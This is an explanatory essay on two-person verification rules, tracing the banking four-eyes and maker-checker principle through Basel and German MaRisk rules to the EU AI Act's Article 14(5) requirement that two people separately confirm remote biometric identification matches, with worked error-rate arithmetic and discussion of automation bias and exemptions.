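# Two-person verification rules for AI decisions, from the banking four-eyes principle to the EU AI Act

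## Two-person rules and how banks use them

A two-person verification rule forbids anyone to act on a decision until two people have checked and confirmed it. Bankers usually call it the four-eyes principle, and banks have long applied it to payments and loans. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act now applies the same idea to matches from remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. A verifier is anyone who must check and confirm a result before others may act on it.

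Two verifiers may catch more errors than one, but each may also relax because the other is there. Much may depend on how the organisation sets up the check. Banks are a sensible place to begin because their supervisors have explained in some detail what the second person is for.

### One payment from entry to release

Suppose a company in the United States wants to wire $48,500 to a supplier. A clerk in its accounts department logs in to the bank's website and opens the wire form. The fields vary by bank. In Vista Bank's *Wire Transfer User Guide* (2026), they include the type of wire, the account the money comes from, the amount, and the effective date, which can be up to 180 days ahead.

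Banks use an arrangement called maker-checker, in which one person (the maker) enters a transaction and a different person (the checker) must approve it before any money moves. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, described the version that Citi offers to business customers. A company that switches it on decides which types and values of payment need a checker, and names a pool of people who may do the checking. Kayhan advised having at least three, so that somebody can approve when a colleague is ill or on holiday. When a clerk enters a payment that needs approval, the request goes to the pool, and one member opens it on a separate device, verifies it and releases the payment.

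The checker sees the clerk's request, but can spot a wrong digit in the account number or an extra zero in the amount only by knowing the right figures or having the supplier's invoice. Kayhan's account of the process includes no step requiring the checker to open the invoice.

The order then reaches the bank, where another pair of people may handle it. According to the US guidance *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an operator keys the order into FedLine, the system through which banks reach the Federal Reserve, and a second member of staff should verify it "for accuracy and authorization" before it goes out. The verifier has to confirm that the details match what the customer ordered and that whoever gave the order had the right to give it. The bank should keep accurate records of every payment request. When a customer orders by telephone, it should record the call and keep the tape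 for at least 30 days.

Software can hold staff to this sequence. The Federal Reserve (2019) described a setting that holds all outgoing messages, or only those above a dollar value the bank chooses, until someone with supervisor access has reviewed them. For transfers that banks make offline in an emergency, the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Offline Services as a Limited Contingency Tool* bars the same person from both originating and verifying a transaction. Examiners of US credit unions follow the NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures* to review the separation of duties, the list of authorised staff, the limits on each user, the dual-control verification and the audit logs. Such a log can show that two different users handled the $48,500, but not whether the second one read the payment.

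### Three forms under one name

Maker-checker is one application of segregation of duties, the broader principle of dividing a process so that no single person controls every step. "Four eyes" is a looser term. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, uses it in its Core Principles to mean "segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets, double signatures". What people do under these terms varies, and this section distinguishes three forms.

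Some two-person rules require two people to act together, so that neither can complete the action alone. Bank vaults are an everyday example. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist from the US deposit insurer, directs examiners to determine whether staff open and close the vault under dual control. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on risk, describes a more extreme example, in which two missile officers each hold the key to one of two locks on a safe. The safe contains the codes they use to check a launch order, and both must agree that the order is valid. They then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Much of the enforcement comes from the locks and the distance between the slots, so even an officer who is bored or overly trusting has to be in the room and turn a key.

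In a maker-checker process, one person finishes a piece of work and a second person reviews it. The reviewer starts from an existing answer and has to find a reason to object to it, so the easiest course is to approve it.

In a third arrangement, two people judge the same case separately. Two credit analysts might each rate a borrower and only then compare their ratings. If the second does not know what the first concluded, the procedure is called blind verification. Its advantage over a review is that it reveals a disagreement even when neither analyst suspects a mistake. It also takes more work, since both analysts have to do the whole job.

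A rule that requires only two signatures doesn't specify which of these an organisation must adopt. Adding the word "independent" doesn't specify it either. The Open Risk Manual's definition requires the second person to be "independent and competent", but this describes the person rather than the checking method, so a fully independent checker may still see the maker's answer on the screen.

### Fraud and error

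Supervisors tend to cite two benefits of these rules together, accuracy and a lower risk of fraud, though the two arise in different ways. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), part of its manual for bank examiners, justifies segregation of duties on the grounds that one person's work serves as proof of the accuracy of another's, and that the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably" when two or more people take part.

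The two-person rule makes fraud harder because a thief needs an accomplice. A dishonest clerk who can enter a wire but not release it must find a willing colleague, share the money, and risk being reported. Much of the benefit comes from clerks who never attempt fraud because they expect a check, and Kayhan describes dual approval as a deterrent to internal fraud. The rule also helps against outsiders. A criminal who has stolen one employee's password can create a payment but still needs a second person to release it. Value limits weaken the protection somewhat, since a thief who knows that only wires above $10,000 go to a checker can send several for $9,000.

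Errors do not respond to deterrence. A clerk who swaps two digits has no plan to abandon, so the second person helps only by looking, and by looking well enough to notice. Some invented figures make the point. Say that clerks get one payment in 1,000 wrong, and that a checker who reads a payment properly catches nine mistakes in ten. One wrong payment in 10,000 then gets through. If the checker reads only half of the payments and clicks through the rest, the number rises to 5.5 in 10,000. If the checker reads none, it is 10 in 10,000, exactly as if there were no checker, although the log contains two approvals for every wire. In general, the error rate after the check is

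e × (1 − r × c),

where e is the maker's error rate, r the share of payments that the checker actually reads, and c the share of mistakes that the checker catches when reading. The formula takes e as fixed. If clerks grow careless because they know that someone will check, e goes up and the gain shrinks further. Reading is not always enough either, as Citibank's payment errors showed.

Scams fall between the two purposes. When a fraudster talks an honest clerk into paying a false invoice, there is a criminal, but the clerk is only mistaken and needs no accomplice inside the company. Kayhan hopes that a second person reviewing the payment will spot the attempt before the money leaves. This review relies on the error mechanism, which depends on r and c.

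In practice, protection against dishonest staff also depends on the second person reading some of what they approve. A clerk whose colleague approves everything unread can steal without an accomplice. The clerk has to know about the colleague's habit in advance, whereas a typing error gets past an inattentive checker without anyone planning it.

### What supervisors require for transactions

In January 1998, after several banks had suffered large losses, the Basel Committee circulated a draft *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems*. Its seventh principle says that senior management should ensure appropriate segregation of duties, avoid giving anyone conflicting responsibilities, and identify, minimise and monitor areas where conflicts of interest could arise. The Committee wrote that a lack of segregation had "played a major role" in the significant losses at banks, and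 that effective controls could probably have prevented them. The supervisors drew this conclusion from cases that had gone wrong and did not compare those banks with others that had equally weak controls but lost nothing, so the draft is better evidence of why supervisors wanted the rule than of how well it works. The Committee issued the final version, *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*, that September, and its status is still "Current".

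The Core Principles are more specific about which duties to separate. Principle 26 calls for separating the functions that commit the bank, pay out its funds, and account for its assets and liabilities. A trader who agrees a deal should therefore not also send the money or enter the deal in the books. Supervisors must also check that staff in the back office and the control functions have enough expertise and authority to be "an effective check and balance" to the units that bring in business. This second requirement addresses the quality of the second check, which a rule requiring only two signatures does not.

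Germany has one of the more detailed rules for loans in the MaRisk, the minimum requirements for risk management that the financial supervisor BaFin sets for banks. The current version is BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), dated 30 June 2026. Banks must separate the *Markt*, the sales side that deals with borrowers and proposes loans, from the *Marktfolge*, the risk side, all the way up to the management board. Depending on the type, size, complexity and riskiness of the loan, a lending decision needs two votes in favour, one from each side.

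When a toolmaker asks its bank for a €2 million loan, for example, the account manager on the sales side prepares the case and votes for it. The file then goes to a colleague on the risk side, who must carry out at least a substantive plausibility check. This colleague need not repeat the sales side's work, but must judge whether the decision is comprehensible and defensible. That means assessing how sound the sales vote is and whether the amount and form of the loan are justifiable. BaFin requires that the colleague have access to all the essential loan documents, not only the summary, a guarantee that the checker of the $48,500 wire lacked.

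If the two sides disagree, the bank must either refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level. If a committee decides, the bank must set the required majority so that the other members cannot outvote the risk side. Either side can therefore stop a loan at its own level. The remaining mistakes will tend to be refusals of sound borrowers, which a supervisor worried about bank failures will presumably accept.

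Under the German two-vote rule, the second voter has to assess the first vote and so has to read it. The rule therefore requires a review rather than two separate judgements. It provides an unusual amount of support for the reviewer, and it does not require a blind vote.

The two-vote rule has many exceptions. A bank may require only one vote for loans that carry no material risk, which BaFin expects to include standardised retail lending. One vote may also be enough when a third party initiated the loan, as when a customer's own bank brings an application to a development bank. A member of the management board may take lending decisions alone within a personal limit, but the bank must still collect both votes where the risk calls for them and highlight in its risk report any decision that departs from them. Very small institutions, with an average balance sheet of no more than €1 billion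 over four years, can do without the two votes if their managers handle the risky loans themselves and the scale and complexity of the lending make this proportionate. Under the earlier rules, Mondaq reported, a bank could waive the separation only if it had no more than €100 million in loans, only two senior managers and a simple structure. The largest banks are now outside the MaRisk because the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises them directly, though some might keep applying selected parts voluntarily, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026).

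### Two people at the top of the bank

European law also has a quite different two-person rule. Under Article 13(1) of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), authorities may license a bank only if "at least two persons effectively direct the business". The EBA (2012), the EU's banking authority, had already cited this requirement from Article 11(1) of a 2006 directive.

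Article 13 governs management, whereas the Basel and German rules govern transactions. It requires at least two people to run a bank, even one with flawless maker-checker controls, but it does not require anyone to countersign a payment or a loan. A bank with two capable executives would therefore comply even if a single clerk could wire millions unchecked.

The directive requires two people who both run the bank, so a person who only supervises the other does not count. Several regional banks of the French group Crédit Agricole wanted the chairmen of their boards to count as "effective directors" as well, but the ECB refused. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Incompatibility*, the ECB reasoned that effective directors hold executive functions, which differ from a chairman's supervisory ones. The banks went to court and lost, in the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment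 of the General Court* (2018). The requirement guards against one person running a bank alone, and it offers little evidence on whether a second look catches mistakes.

### Why duality is thought to secure compliance

Two-person rules for transactions assume that if two employees must both take part, each will keep the other honest and careful. Engdahl (2014), in *Ensuring regulatory compliance in banking and finance through effective controls*, used cases from Swedish banking and finance where this had failed to examine what must be true of the two employees for it to work.

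In those cases the control persons neglected to review and approve their colleagues' work. Engdahl emphasizes gullibility, loyalty and dependency among the employees. The neglect also had no effect on the control persons' own jobs. Some of the breakdowns even encouraged crime, so a two-person control that exists only on paper may be worse than having no control.

From this, Engdahl derives three conditions for effective dual control. The two people need relative autonomy from each other and what he calls third-party dependence, which presumably means that they answer to somebody outside the pair rather than to each other. Their tasks must also be interdependent, so that a person who skips the check has trouble with their own work.

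The wire transfer only half meets the last condition. If the checker doesn't click, the payment stops and someone will soon complain, but if the checker clicks without paying attention, the payment goes through. A junior checker who works for the maker would also fail the other two conditions, and no audit log would show it. BaFin's separation of sales from risk up to board level looks like an attempt to secure the first two conditions through organisational structure, since the risk officer who votes on the toolmaker's loan does not report to the head of sales.

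Engdahl chose these cases because he wanted to explain failures, so we cannot use them to estimate how often dual controls fail. But they give us reason to doubt that a second person will check just because a rule requires one.

### The same problem in a face search

A payment checker reviews what a colleague typed, but in the searches that the AI Act covers, software produces the first result. For example, a police force may have a still from a shop's security camera and want to identify the man in it. Software compares the still with a database of custody photographs and returns one candidate with a high similarity score. Two officers must each confirm the match before anyone may act on it.

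A false match is a finding that two images show the same person when they do not. For example, if both officers confirm a match but the man in the custody photograph was never in the shop, the police may arrest the wrong man. A missed match is a failure to confirm that two images show the same person when they do, as when one officer rejects the candidate although he is the man on camera. Because either officer can block a confirmation, a second verifier can prevent false matches but can also cause missed ones, much as the German voting rule can lead banks to turn away sound borrowers.

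Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or recommends. The first officer sees the high score, looks for resemblances, and misses an ear of the wrong shape. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. The second officer compares the two faces for only a few seconds because a colleague has already confirmed the match, and that colleague may have hurried too, knowing someone else would check.

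## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on those who make or use the "high-risk" ones. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the two-person rule does not apply yet.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Its fifth paragraph adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, under which an organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two suitable people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the whole article.

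### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) refers to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The definition is broader than face search, the usual example. It applies whatever technology or type of biometric data the system uses, according to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Recital 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists voice, gait, heart rate and odour among the relevant features. A program that tries to identify a voice from an intercepted call by searching a database of recordings should therefore also need two verifiers.

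Recital 15 excludes from the rule systems whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, whether to unlock a device, use a service or enter a building. A phone that unlocks by face is excluded because it compares the user's face with one stored face to confirm that the user is the owner. An airport gate that compares a traveller with her passport photograph is also excluded. The rule does cover an airport camera that compares everyone who walks past with a watchlist.

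The lawmakers' reason for the exclusion was that one-to-one checks are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. Such checks also give the software far fewer chances to pick the wrong person. Let f be the chance that it wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and N the number of people in the database. If the person in the image is not in the database, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

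1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison. A stranger who picks up a phone has that chance of unlocking it, because the phone makes only one comparison. A police search through a million custody photographs would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. These figures are invented and real comparisons are not fully independent, but they show why a second check is worth more after a search than after an unlocking.

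### What must happen before anyone acts

The phrase "no action or decision" is broad. In the example of the still from the shop's camera, arresting the man is plainly an action. Visiting his home or requesting his phone records also counts on an ordinary reading, so a police force could not avoid the rule simply by calling the match an investigative lead. But the rule covers only steps taken on the basis of an identification. If the software finds no match and the police drop the case, no one has to verify that result, even if the man's photograph was in the database.

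The rule is therefore aimed at false matches. Recital 73, reproduced in full in Holistic AI's *Recital 73*, justifies it by the "significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match". The recital also makes compliance easier by allowing the two verifiers to come from one body or several, and one of them to be the person operating the system. In the shop case, the officer who ran the search and a colleague could be the two verifiers, so each match would require one extra person's time.

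"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company. Software, including a second face-recognition program, therefore cannot be one of the two verifiers, however accurate it is.

If the two people disagree, the deployer may not act on the single confirmation, but Article 14(5), unlike BaFin's rule for loans, includes no procedure for what happens next. It doesn't prevent a police force from asking a third officer, and two confirmations out of three would seem to satisfy the words "at least two". If each officer independently confirmed one false match in ten, requiring two officers to agree would let through 1% of false matches. Using a third officer to settle disagreements would raise that to 2.8%, and asking more officers until two had confirmed the match would raise it further.

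Both verifiers must also have the "necessary competence, training and authority", but the Act sets no test for any of these. Competence matters because comparing unfamiliar faces is hard, and authority matters because a verifier must be able to reject a match. A trainee who countersigns the matches of the sergeant who writes her appraisals arguably lacks this authority, whatever her job description. The Act has no equivalent of the German separation between sales and risk staff, and it does not require the two verifiers to answer to different superiors, though Engdahl's conditions for effective dual control suggest they should.

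### How provider and deployer share the duty

The Act distinguishes the provider from the deployer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Recital 73* defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer as the body that uses it. In the shop case, a software company is the provider and the police force is the deployer.

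Article 14(5) is addressed mainly to the provider of the AI system, although only the deployer, such as a police force, can decide whether to arrest someone. It requires that the oversight measures in Article 14(3) "be such as to ensure" that the deployer does not act without confirmation from two people. The provider builds some of these measures into the product where this is technically feasible, and identifies others before the product goes on the market for the deployer to carry out.

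For instance, the company could design the software so that nobody can export a match until two user accounts have confirmed it. An officer could then no longer send an unchecked name to a patrol car through the system, but he could still read the name off the screen and phone the car, and two colleagues could still share a password. The company would have to deal with these risks in its instructions, for example by telling forces to give every verifier a personal login.

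Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for using the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions are vague, the two-person rule will depend largely on how seriously the deployer takes these general duties.

Article 12(3) adds a logging requirement. For remote biometric identification, the system must be able to record at least:

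- when each use began and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The fourth item connects the log to the two-person rule. Under recital 73, it "could be sufficient" for the log to record the two verifications automatically, so a deployer may not need signed forms or written reasons. Automatic recording takes little work and lets an inspector count the verifications. But the minimum log has the same weakness as the bank's audit log. It would show that officers A and B both confirmed the match, but not necessarily how long each spent on it or whether B could see A's answer. It also need not show that officer C rejected the match earlier, unless C counts as someone involved in verifying the result, as he probably should.

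A draft European standard may provide some of this detail. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, on logging, has a heading for each of the four items, including "Natural persons involved in review".

### How the wording changed

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already barred the user of a system, as it then called the deployer, from acting on an identification unless at least two natural persons had verified and confirmed it. The proposal did not include the word "separately", mention competence, or provide an exemption.

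The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its version in December 2022. It added the word "separately", the exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and the recital that says the operator can be one of the two verifiers and that logging the verifications can be enough. The Parliament's version of June 2023 had neither "separately" nor the exemption, but it required the two people to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

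The negotiators had a larger dispute over real-time biometric surveillance, which the Parliament wanted to ban completely. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that the two sides reached a provisional agreement in December 2023 after three days of talks. They settled the technical details in early February 2024, and the Parliament passed the law in March. The final Article 14(5) includes the Council's word "separately" and its exemption, along with the Parliament's requirement that the verifiers be qualified.

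### Whether "separately" means blind

Whether the second verifier may review the first one's answer or must work blind depends largely on one word.

The ordinary meaning of "separately" supports a blind check. If officer B sees A's verdict before looking at the faces, B's verification depends partly on A's, so the two are hardly separate. The Commission's draft already required two people, so the Council must have wanted "separately" to add something. A blind check also fits the rule's purpose, because a second opinion that merely follows the first does little to prevent a false match.

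On the narrower reading, "separately" means that each person must carry out and record their own verification. Two officers could not hold one meeting and have the senior one sign for both, but the second could see what the first had decided. Supporters of this reading can point out that EU lawmakers often use "independent" in the Act, for example for the authorities that supervise the market, but chose a weaker word here. Under Recital 73, the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and an automatic log can serve as evidence. A log that identifies two people does not show that either checked blind, without seeing the other's decision. The Council wrote both the word and the recital, so it is less likely that it meant to require blind checks without mentioning them.

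Allowing the operator to be a verifier adds only weak support for the narrower reading. An officer can run the search, record a verdict, and pass the two images to a colleague without revealing the verdict, which only requires the software to hide one field on the screen.

The recital's legal weight is also open to dispute. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. But a recital can help interpret an unclear word, and "separately" is unclear. If the court decides that the word requires blind verification, a deployer whose logs show only two names will not be able to rely on recital 73.

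The narrower reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail as the legal minimum. To be safe, a provider can design for the stricter one with little extra effort, since hiding the first verifier's answer from the second satisfies both. The experiments on blind checking bear on whether this also catches more errors. Even a fully blind second verifier would normally know that the software had proposed the match, so verifying "separately" at most keeps the two people from influencing each other, and the software can still influence both.

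### The exemption

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The Act defines law enforcement to include activities carried out on behalf of the police, so this exemption might also cover a private laboratory that runs face searches for a police force.

Recital 73 gives only one reason for this, the "specificities" of these areas. More concrete reasons might be that a live alert about a kidnapper in a railway station may be useful for only a minute or two, or that a small border post may have one trained officer on duty at night. Other safeguards also apply to police use of these systems. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26(10) bars the police, including exempt forces, from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an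 adverse legal effect on someone.

One objection to the exemption is that it covers the main users of biometric identification, since police forces and border agencies have large databases of faces and the legal power to search them. EU data protection law strictly limits biometric identification by private companies, so without the police the rule might apply to only a few cases, such as a football club that has permission to screen for banned supporters. The exemption also fits badly with the reason for the rule. A false match by the police can lead to someone being detained, which is far more serious than a fan missing an afternoon of football. If the consequences of a mistake justify a second verifier, the case for one is strongest in the areas where governments may do without it.

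Two features of the text soften the objection. First, the exemption applies only where a law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police chief can't drop the second check just because it is inconvenient, and in a country with no such law the rule applies in full. Second, the word "disproportionate" should require a reason connected to the circumstances. The kidnapper in the station is a decent reason, but a detective searching with a still from last week's shoplifting can easily wait an hour for a colleague.

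The Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with some exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, including that the system works in real time. Searches of stored images therefore fall outside the ban, and a second verifier is both more practical and more necessary for them. A legislature could exempt only live alerts from the two-person rule and keep it for everything else. But the Act does not require it to be so selective, and the word "considers" leaves unclear how explicit the exempting law must be.

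### The other approach: awareness of automation bias

Article 14 has a second safeguard against careless verification. Paragraph 4(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement applies to all high-risk systems and, unlike the two-person rule, has no exemption for the police.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found that the duty in paragraph 4(b) falls on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions but not all the causes of the problem. Workload, training and the working environment also affect how much people rely on a machine. The deployer controls these, but paragraph 4(b) does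 not address the deployer.

In the shop case, the company can put a warning next to the similarity score, but it can't do much about a police force that gives each officer 200 matches to confirm in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty. Article 26 already requires deployers to assign competent and trained people, so Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Articles 14 and 26 together as also covering awareness of automation bias. They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement, which they think would not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

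Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves that bias caused it. An alert officer can also mistake one face for another. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could review the working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing that an officer confirmed 40 matches in two minutes would be persuasive evidence. The minimum log under Article 12(3) may not show how quickly matches were confirmed, so providers have a good reason to record more.

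They also warn that nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. Their main example is hiring, where people disagree about what counts as a fair selection. This is less of a problem for face searches, because the man either was or was not in the shop, although the police may never find out which.

Laux and Ruschemeier do not analyse the two-person rule, but comparing it with paragraph 4(b) shows its appeal. An inspector can count verifiers far more easily than measure awareness. The rule also changes the procedure, whereas a warning relies on people to behave differently within the same procedure. Its weakness is that the second verifier may be just as inclined to trust the software as the first. The drafters appear to have seen the two provisions as complementary, since paragraph 5 applies "in addition".

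Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the lawmakers showed more concern about people wrongly following a machine than about people wrongly overruling it. A rule that lets either verifier block a match likewise guards more against wrongly accepting the machine's match than against wrongly rejecting it.

### The timetable and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including Article 14(5), now apply from 2 December 2027. The amending law changed dozens of provisions but not Articles 12, 14 or 26, so the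 two-person rule is the same as in 2024.

The transitional provisions reduce the rule's reach further. The Act covers a system already on the market before the December 2027 date only once its design changes significantly, and the date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A football club could therefore buy a face-recognition system in 2029 and remain outside the two-person rule if the manufacturer had sold the first unit of the same model in 2027 and had not changed the design since. Private users, whom the exemption leaves under the rule, may thus avoid it for years by keeping old models. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, although the public users may get an exemption from the two-person rule.

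Standards could answer some of the questions the Act leaves open. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. One such standard for the AI Act took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but it covers quality management and not human oversight.

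The standard that does is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of part 3 of the series, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and invited public comments until 7 October. The table of contents lists a separate clause on remote biometric identification. One heading in that clause, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", sounds like the locked export button. Another, on the competence of reviewers, could make the Parliament's addition more specific. A third is "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". The drafters evidently think that two reviewers need something to keep them independent, which gives some support to the stricter reading of "separately". However, the heading could cover many mechanisms, and a technical committee can't settle what the law means.

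In the meantime, providers have little official help. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to human oversight that is not legally binding, and neither of its examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, involves two people checking a face.

Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. They compare checklist audits, which would check whether the deployer has trained its staff and whether there is a stop button, with experiments, which would measure how many of the system's errors people catch when using it. For the two-person rule, an auditor with a checklist would check whether the log shows two names for each match. An auditor running an experiment would insert known false matches into the queue and count how many get past both verifiers. The experiment would cost far more, and its result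 might not apply to another force with different staff, but only the experiment would show whether the second person was actually checking the matches.

The draft has a heading on testing for automation bias, so it may ask for something of this kind. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, described an exceptional shortcut for urgent AI standards in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the response to the public enquiry is positive, they can publish without a formal vote and address the comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut here, an objection that the independence clause is too weak would not change the first edition.

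## The case that a second verifier raises scrutiny

Supporters of two-person rules expect the second person to catch slips the first missed. They also expect the first person to take more care, knowing that a colleague has to agree. With named approvals, managers know whom to question when something goes wrong, and waiting for a second consent gives people time to reconsider a hasty decision. Simple arithmetic shows how many slips a second verifier could catch, but the psychological evidence on whether people take more care is more mixed.

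### Banks, police and lawmakers

The Basel Committee warns in *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of its guidelines for banks, that people with conflicting duties and no dual controls may conceal losses or errors. For example, a trader can turn an honest mistake into fraud by hiding one bad deal and making riskier ones to win the money back. A colleague who had to approve the first deal would know about it early. The Committee also wants banks to evaluate the required approvals to ensure "accountability to an appropriate level of management".

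The argument about haste fits payment scams best. As Kayhan notes, a fraudster who has tricked one employee still has to get past a second. Even if the second employee notices nothing, the first has time to phone the supplier while waiting. For face searches, EU lawmakers were concerned with the harm that an incorrect match can do to someone. They did not make the argument about haste, and in recital 73, which Holistic AI reproduces, they treated delay as a drawback to be minimized.

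South Wales Police had a two-person check for live face recognition before the AI Act existed. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers could stop someone because of an alert only after two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on it. The judges in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a legal challenge to the system, called the use of the human eye "an important safeguard".

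In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal was less persuaded by this "human failsafe" and held that it did not satisfy the force's legal duty to consider how its policies might affect people of different races and sexes. One reason was that people also make mistakes, and English judges already warn juries how easily a witness can misidentify a stranger. Another was that the force had never found out whether the software was biased. The court did not estimate how many errors the two people caught, so its ruling is little evidence of whether the check worked. But it does mean a British force can't use a second verifier as an excuse for not testing its software.

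### What two confirmations achieve

Suppose that a face-recognition system produces 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are false matches and 100 are true. Each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches and correctly confirms 90% of the true ones. Suppose also that the two verifiers make their mistakes independently. The results then depend on whose confirmation the police need before they act:

| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed (of 900) | True matches confirmed (of 100) |
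|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90 | 90 |
| Both of two verifiers | 9 | 81 |
| Either of two verifiers | 171 | 99 |

With one verifier, the police act on 180 matches, half of which are wrong. When two verifiers must both confirm a match, the police act on 90, 81 of which are correct. For a person stopped because of a match, the chance that the match is wrong falls from 50% to 10%.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general version for organisations choosing among good and bad projects. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the chance that both approve it is p². The chance that at least one approves it is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), because the second reviewer can approve what the first rejected. Setting p to 0.1 for false matches and 0.9 for true ones gives the figures in the table.

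The second verifier need not double the work. Sah and Stiglitz point out that in an organisation with several levels, the upper ones review only what the lower ones send up. In the example, the first verifier would look at 1,000 alerts and the second only at the 180 that the first confirmed. But a second verifier who receives only confirmed matches knows what the first concluded, so the check is no longer blind.

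### The price in missed matches

Requiring both confirmations also raises the number of missed matches from 10 to 19. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Requiring two confirmations is better than requiring one if

T × b × p(1 − p) < F × h × q(1 − q).

T and F are the numbers of true and false alerts, and a verifier confirms a share p of the true ones and a share q of the false ones. The benefit of acting on a true match is b, and the harm of acting on a false one is h. Sah and Stiglitz derived the same condition for choosing between "both must approve" and "either may approve". In the example it becomes 9b < 81h, so the second verifier is worth having if finding a wanted person matters less than nine times as much as sparing an innocent one.

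People will disagree about b and h, because the wanted person may be anyone from a shoplifter to a murderer, and the innocent one may lose anything from a minute to a job. The local news site SE Londoner reported that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a mistaken identification, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

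F and T are easier to measure, and for live cameras they have changed a lot. In South Wales, 208 of the 290 alerts between mid-2017 and June 2018 were false, or 72%. In London, according to SE Londoner, the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts, none of them false, from the first four deployments of January 2026, when about 61,000 people passed the cameras.

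Police forces often publish the share of all scanned faces that set off a false alert, such as the 0.0003% in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Verifiers see only the alerts, so the relevant figure for them is the share of alerts that are false, which is much higher at 0.56%.

At that rate, 1,000 alerts would include about six false matches and 994 true ones. With the verifiers from the example, requiring a second confirmation would prevent about half a false match and lose about 89 true ones. The loss would probably be smaller in practice. It would be about ten if verifiers recognised 99% of true matches, which seems possible with good photographs. The benefit may also be larger, because the few false alerts that good software produces are likely to involve people who look very alike, and a single verifier would wrongly confirm more than 10% of those. Even so,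 the case for a second verifier is much weaker when the camera's alerts are nearly always correct.

The case is stronger for searches of stored images. If software returns the ten closest faces from a database with one photograph per person, at least nine of the ten are wrong, however good the software is. This gives lawmakers another reason to limit any exemption from the two-person rule to live alerts.

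### When one alert is enough

The AI Act's rule makes it harder to declare a match, whereas a second person searching for faults usually makes it easier to declare a fault. Suppose two inspectors independently examine 1,000 aircraft parts, 100 of them cracked, and either can reject a part. If each finds 90% of the cracked parts, together they find 99%, so one cracked part gets through instead of ten. If each also rejects 10% of the sound parts by mistake, together they reject 171 sound parts instead of 90.

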